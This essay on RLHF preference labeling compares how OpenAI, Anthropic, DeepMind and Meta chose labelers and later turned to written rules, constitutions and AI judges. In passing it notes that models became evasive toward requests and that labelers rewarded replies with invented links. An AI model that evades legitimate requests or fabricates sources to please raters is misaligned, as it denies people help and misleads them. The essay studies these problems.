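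This preference can be reasonable, because a longer summary can include more of the post, but training can exaggerate it. Park and colleagues trained a model directly on each dataset, and the models' outputs were on average about twice as long as the texts in the data. They then added a length penalty. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, those trained with the penalty won up to 20% more comparisons on HH-RLHF and 15% more on TL;DR. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and it tends to favor longer answers, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a bias toward short ones.

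The labeler codes in OpenAI's release would let researchers measure how often each labeler chose the longer summary. If a few labelers almost always did, the company could have corrected them individually, as it did with other disagreements. If nearly everyone leaned slightly toward length, the cause was more likely the instructions or a real advantage of longer summaries. Researchers can't run the same test on HH-RLHF unless Anthropic releases data showing which worker made each choice.

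## Whose judgment should set the standard, and what later projects chose

Researchers at both companies doubted that their own approach gave the right standard for contested questions. Those at OpenAI thought researchers were probably the wrong people to judge such questions, and those at Anthropic said they had left open how a deployed model should behave. Both companies have since set out their standards in public documents, written by employees with some input from outsiders. They mostly cited scale, speed and transparency as their reasons, and only occasionally the quality of the labels.

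### The case for researchers

The people who build a model are responsible for what it does, and they know what they were trying to teach it. If labelers have a different idea of a good answer, the model will learn theirs, and the builders may not notice until training is over. This happened to OpenAI in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely because of it.

Anthropic's experience also supports the argument. Bai and colleagues could call the workers' preference for dead links a problem only because they had their own standard, under which a made-up link is a lie. If the workers' choices had defined "helpful", a reply with an impressive fake link would have counted as helpful.

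A standard set by researchers is also easier to criticize. OpenAI listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, so a reader who thinks accuracy should come before clarity can object to the order. Outsiders had to analyze thousands of comparisons to learn what Anthropic's workers tended to reward.

The main objection comes from OpenAI's own researchers. Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly easy to decide what makes a good summary, but they thought researchers' labels were probably not a suitable gold standard for tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave. They recommended that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

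InstructGPT was much closer to that kind of task, but candidates still scored higher on its screening test when they agreed with researchers about which text was sensitive. The question about cultural groups partly met the 2020 recommendation, but it could conflict with the sensitivity test. OpenAI wanted labelers who knew these groups well, yet a candidate with that knowledge could lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers about what a group's members find offensive.

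Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that this was the right standard, or that preferences should come from OpenAI's researchers, its labelers or its customers. Customers mattered because they wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI had admitted them from a waitlist that started with its employees' networks. Customers can also want things that their users don't. If a company asks for a message that will bring people back to its app every night, a labeler who sees only the prompt may rate the most manipulative draft as the most helpful.

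Defenders of researchers can reply that somebody has to choose a standard. Ouyang and colleagues argue that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. They suggest giving extra weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

In a hypothetical team of 40 labelers, four belong to a minority group, and the team compares a harsh joke about that group with a mild one. All four prefer the mild joke. The other 36 split 24 to 12 in favor of the harsh one, so it wins 24 to 16. If each group member's label counted three times, the jokes would tie at 24. Someone would still have to choose that weight and the jokes it applied to, and at OpenAI that would presumably have been the researchers. OpenAI also usually collected one label per comparison, so it would rarely have known about such a split.

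Ouyang and colleagues also propose models that different groups could adapt to their own values. This would reduce the need to combine different groups' preferences, but one group's model could still affect people outside that group, and someone would have to decide which groups get a model.

There is therefore a good case for letting researchers set the standard on mistakes that a labeler would admit after a second look, such as rewarding a dead link or an invented detail. The case is weak for the joke, because a researcher's label there is one more opinion.

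### Who the labelers were

Both companies surveyed their workers anonymously. The table also includes OpenAI's survey from the 2020 summarization project.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | InstructGPT | Anthropic, select workers | Anthropic, general workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | Not given | 74% | 46% | 25% |
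| College degree or higher | 86% | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| American | 45% | 17% | Not given | Not given |

The published percentages imply that 18 InstructGPT labelers gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Anthropic's survey results don't include nationality, but Bai and colleagues describe their crowdworkers as based in the US.

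Anthropic gave its workers more say than OpenAI did, but drew them from a narrower group of people. This has more to do with where each company recruited than with its view of whose judgment should count. Anthropic had tried international workers on Mechanical Turk and thought their data was worse.

OpenAI's labelers may have varied less in their judgments than in their nationalities, because OpenAI hired them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Nobody can check this by matching survey answers to labels, since the survey was anonymous. Ouyang and colleagues say the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use or be affected by the models, and note that most labelers spoke English and nearly all the data was in English.

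For Anthropic, the select workers are probably the better guide to whose preferences the model learned, because a few prolific workers produced most of the data. But these 28 people are too few to represent a country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and this group was far from random, since they had all chosen this kind of work and impressed a researcher with their writing.

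The workers' location may have affected the model's answers. When someone asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, Anthropic's model said that it had no personal opinion, then added that every US state allows same-sex marriage and that 60% of Americans support it. Bai and colleagues thought this focus on the US might be a problem, and attributed it to training in English by workers in the US.

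### The case for crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training techniques worked, and almost any sensible standard would do for that. If training can make a model behave in ways that these workers call helpful, it can probably also make a model fit someone else's definition. The researchers considered the workers' common sense sufficient for this test. They avoided the separate question of how deployed models should behave, which they said "should not be the provenance of researchers only".

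Another argument for trusting Anthropic's workers is that they wrote their own requests, so they knew what they were asking for. OpenAI's labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could guess wrong. If a woman asks for a short, kind note to a colleague whose mother has died, she can judge better than any researcher whether the reply is what she had in mind. She has no such advantage in judging whether a medical claim is true. The argument is also weaker when a worker asks for something only because she is paid to, since the colleague may not exist.

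One obvious objection is that the few dozen American gig workers in the demographic survey don't represent the public. Another is that Anthropic gave workers guidance. Its longer instructions included graded examples and warnings about invented facts, along with rules that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Most people would probably accept these rules, but Anthropic chose them. A worker who thought adults should be free to ask how to grow cannabis, even where it is illegal, would have had to set that view aside.

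The workers' standard also spread beyond the experiment, because Anthropic released the comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on them. Bai and colleagues had relied on crowdworkers' common sense because they thought it was good enough for testing a method, but other developers ended up using it to decide how their models behave.

In Anthropic's defense, its guidance left most choices open, and a broader group of crowdworkers could correct for the narrowness of the original one. Bai and colleagues also suggested, in what they called a speculative idea, that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality set of preference comparisons. A new kind of governance would give more of society a say in how it created and selected the data. Developers could use the data for training and testing, and it might even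 begin to set standards for AI behavior. They contrasted this with private companies making such decisions opaquely, under structures that give power to people with a financial interest.

This is close to what Stiennon and colleagues had recommended at OpenAI, so the two companies' researchers disagreed less about who should ultimately set the standard than their labeling methods suggest. Neither company followed the shared recommendation, OpenAI when it trained InstructGPT or Anthropic when it trained its assistant.

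### Written rules and AI judges

Later projects mostly relied less on labelers' intuitions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (DeepMind, September 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot for which researchers broke the goal of good behavior into detailed rules. People trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

A labeler who is given a rule can check a reply against it without deciding which of two replies is better overall. To take an invented example, if the rule were that the assistant must not claim to have a body, two labelers with different tastes should usually agree on whether "I hurt my knee running" breaks it. Differences in taste still matter, though, because somebody has to choose the rules. The Sparrow researchers thought that finding good ones would require experts and public participation.

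Anthropic went further in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), which describes training an assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and an AI model judged replies by those principles. The method replaced human feedback only for harmlessness.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the change:

- AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, so that supervision could grow with them.
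- The assistant would explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.
- People could see the principles that governed the model's behavior.
- Researchers could change the goal without collecting new labels.

The last reason matters because Anthropic's workers had already made about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the company had then decided that refusing to discuss drugs was unhelpful, it might have needed to collect thousands of them again. With a constitution, it could edit a sentence and have the model redo its comparisons.

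None of the four reasons is that crowdworkers had chosen the wrong replies. The second is a complaint about the earlier data, but Bai and colleagues had already traced evasive answers partly to how they collected that data, a problem that more accurate workers would not have fixed.

The constitution also made it clearer that researchers were setting the standard. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues had said that researchers alone should not decide how AI behaves. Eight months later, Anthropic's researchers were writing the principles, although outsiders could now read them and object.

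Meta kept human labelers and gave them a stricter standard. Its selection tests for Llama 2 had firm pass marks, unlike OpenAI's soft cutoffs. According to *Llama 2*, Meta told annotators who wrote example answers to put harmlessness above being informative or helpful if a prompt could lead to a problematic response. It also gave them categories of responses that might give users a bad experience, with examples. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data. Annotators at the two companies could therefore have followed their instructions perfectly and still trained the models to handle the same request in opposite ways.

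For its next generation of models, Meta still had annotators compare two replies from different models, but also let them edit a reply, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some prompts therefore have three ranked replies, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Anthropic had tried something similar with a small share of its online data. Editing helps when both replies are bad, a problem that screening labelers can't solve. A labeler who sees two insulting answers can write a decent one instead of only choosing the less insulting one.

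Among open preference datasets, HelpSteer3, Skywork-Reward-V2 and MultiPref all relied at least partly on guided, trained or expert annotators. Other projects use people mainly to check an AI judge. *TaP* used language models to produce its preference labels. On a sample of 300 prompts, each with two replies from different models, it measured how often people agreed with each other, how often the AI judges agreed with each other, and how often the judges agreed with people. It concluded that the AI labels reliably reflected human preferences.

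A check like this can show that an AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but it can't catch a mistake that the judge and the people share, such as preferring answers with invented links.

### The labs' public standards

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) states that the purpose is to let people understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behavior. The draft drew partly on documentation the company already used, so some of the standard was written down before it was made public. OpenAI now uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

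A company with a written standard can test its models directly against it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that newer models followed the Model Spec significantly better than the company's best system of the previous May. OpenAI thought most of the gain came from better training, but some might have come from changes to its policies. If a company relaxes a rule that its model often breaks, the model's score rises even though its behavior is the same. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried to evaluate its crowdworkers while the models kept changing.

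OpenAI has also asked the public about its standard. It first ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey in which OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. The respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't.

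The survey reversed the 2022 screening test, which measured whether labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI was now measuring whether the public agreed with a document its employees had written. A survey of 1,000 people can also estimate opinion much more precisely than a team of 40 labelers can, if the respondents are a fair sample.

But OpenAI still decided which objections to accept, and broad agreement can hide a minority with good reason to object. In the two-joke example, 60% of the team preferred the harsh joke. A larger survey with the same split would measure that 60% more precisely, but the people the joke was about would still be outvoted.

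Anthropic published a much-revised constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Amanda Askell, one of the two lead authors, had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and co-wrote Anthropic's April 2022 paper, so the groups behind the two companies' approaches overlapped.

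Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. Crowdworkers did essentially the same ranking for Anthropic in 2022. The new constitution relies more on reasoning from principles and less on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

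A model that ranks replies by a set of principles has to trade them off against each other, as OpenAI's summary labelers had to do with their six qualities. Publishing the principles therefore reveals only part of the standard, because the standard also depends on how the model interprets them in particular cases.

The document covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models and may not fully fit some specialized ones. Anthropic gave up its copyright in the text, so anyone may reuse or change it. Other developers can therefore adopt Anthropic's standard, as many did by using HH-RLHF, but they can now read it first and remove the parts they dislike.

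### Why the methods changed

The reasons developers gave for moving toward written standards offer only limited support for the idea that they were rejecting crowdworkers' judgment as the standard.

| Choice | Main reason given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's closer supervision of labelers, 2020 | Labelers and researchers had judged quality differently |
| InstructGPT's screening test | Prompts were more varied and sometimes sensitive |
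| Sparrow's rules | Good behavior has many detailed parts |
| *Constitutional AI* | Scale, fewer evasive answers, transparency and faster changes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Public understanding and discussion |
| *TaP*'s AI judges | Automation and scale |

Only the first is a direct complaint about the quality of existing labels. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues called their workers' agreement with researchers poor, but *Constitutional AI* doesn't include this among its reasons. An AI judge would have been attractive even if every worker had chosen perfectly, because it is faster and researchers can give it new instructions at any time.

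Meta's pass marks are better evidence that practitioners valued screening, because Meta had no need to test annotators so strictly unless it expected the results to justify the effort. But this is evidence only of what one company believed about labelers, and a company can adopt an expensive precaution without measuring whether it helps.
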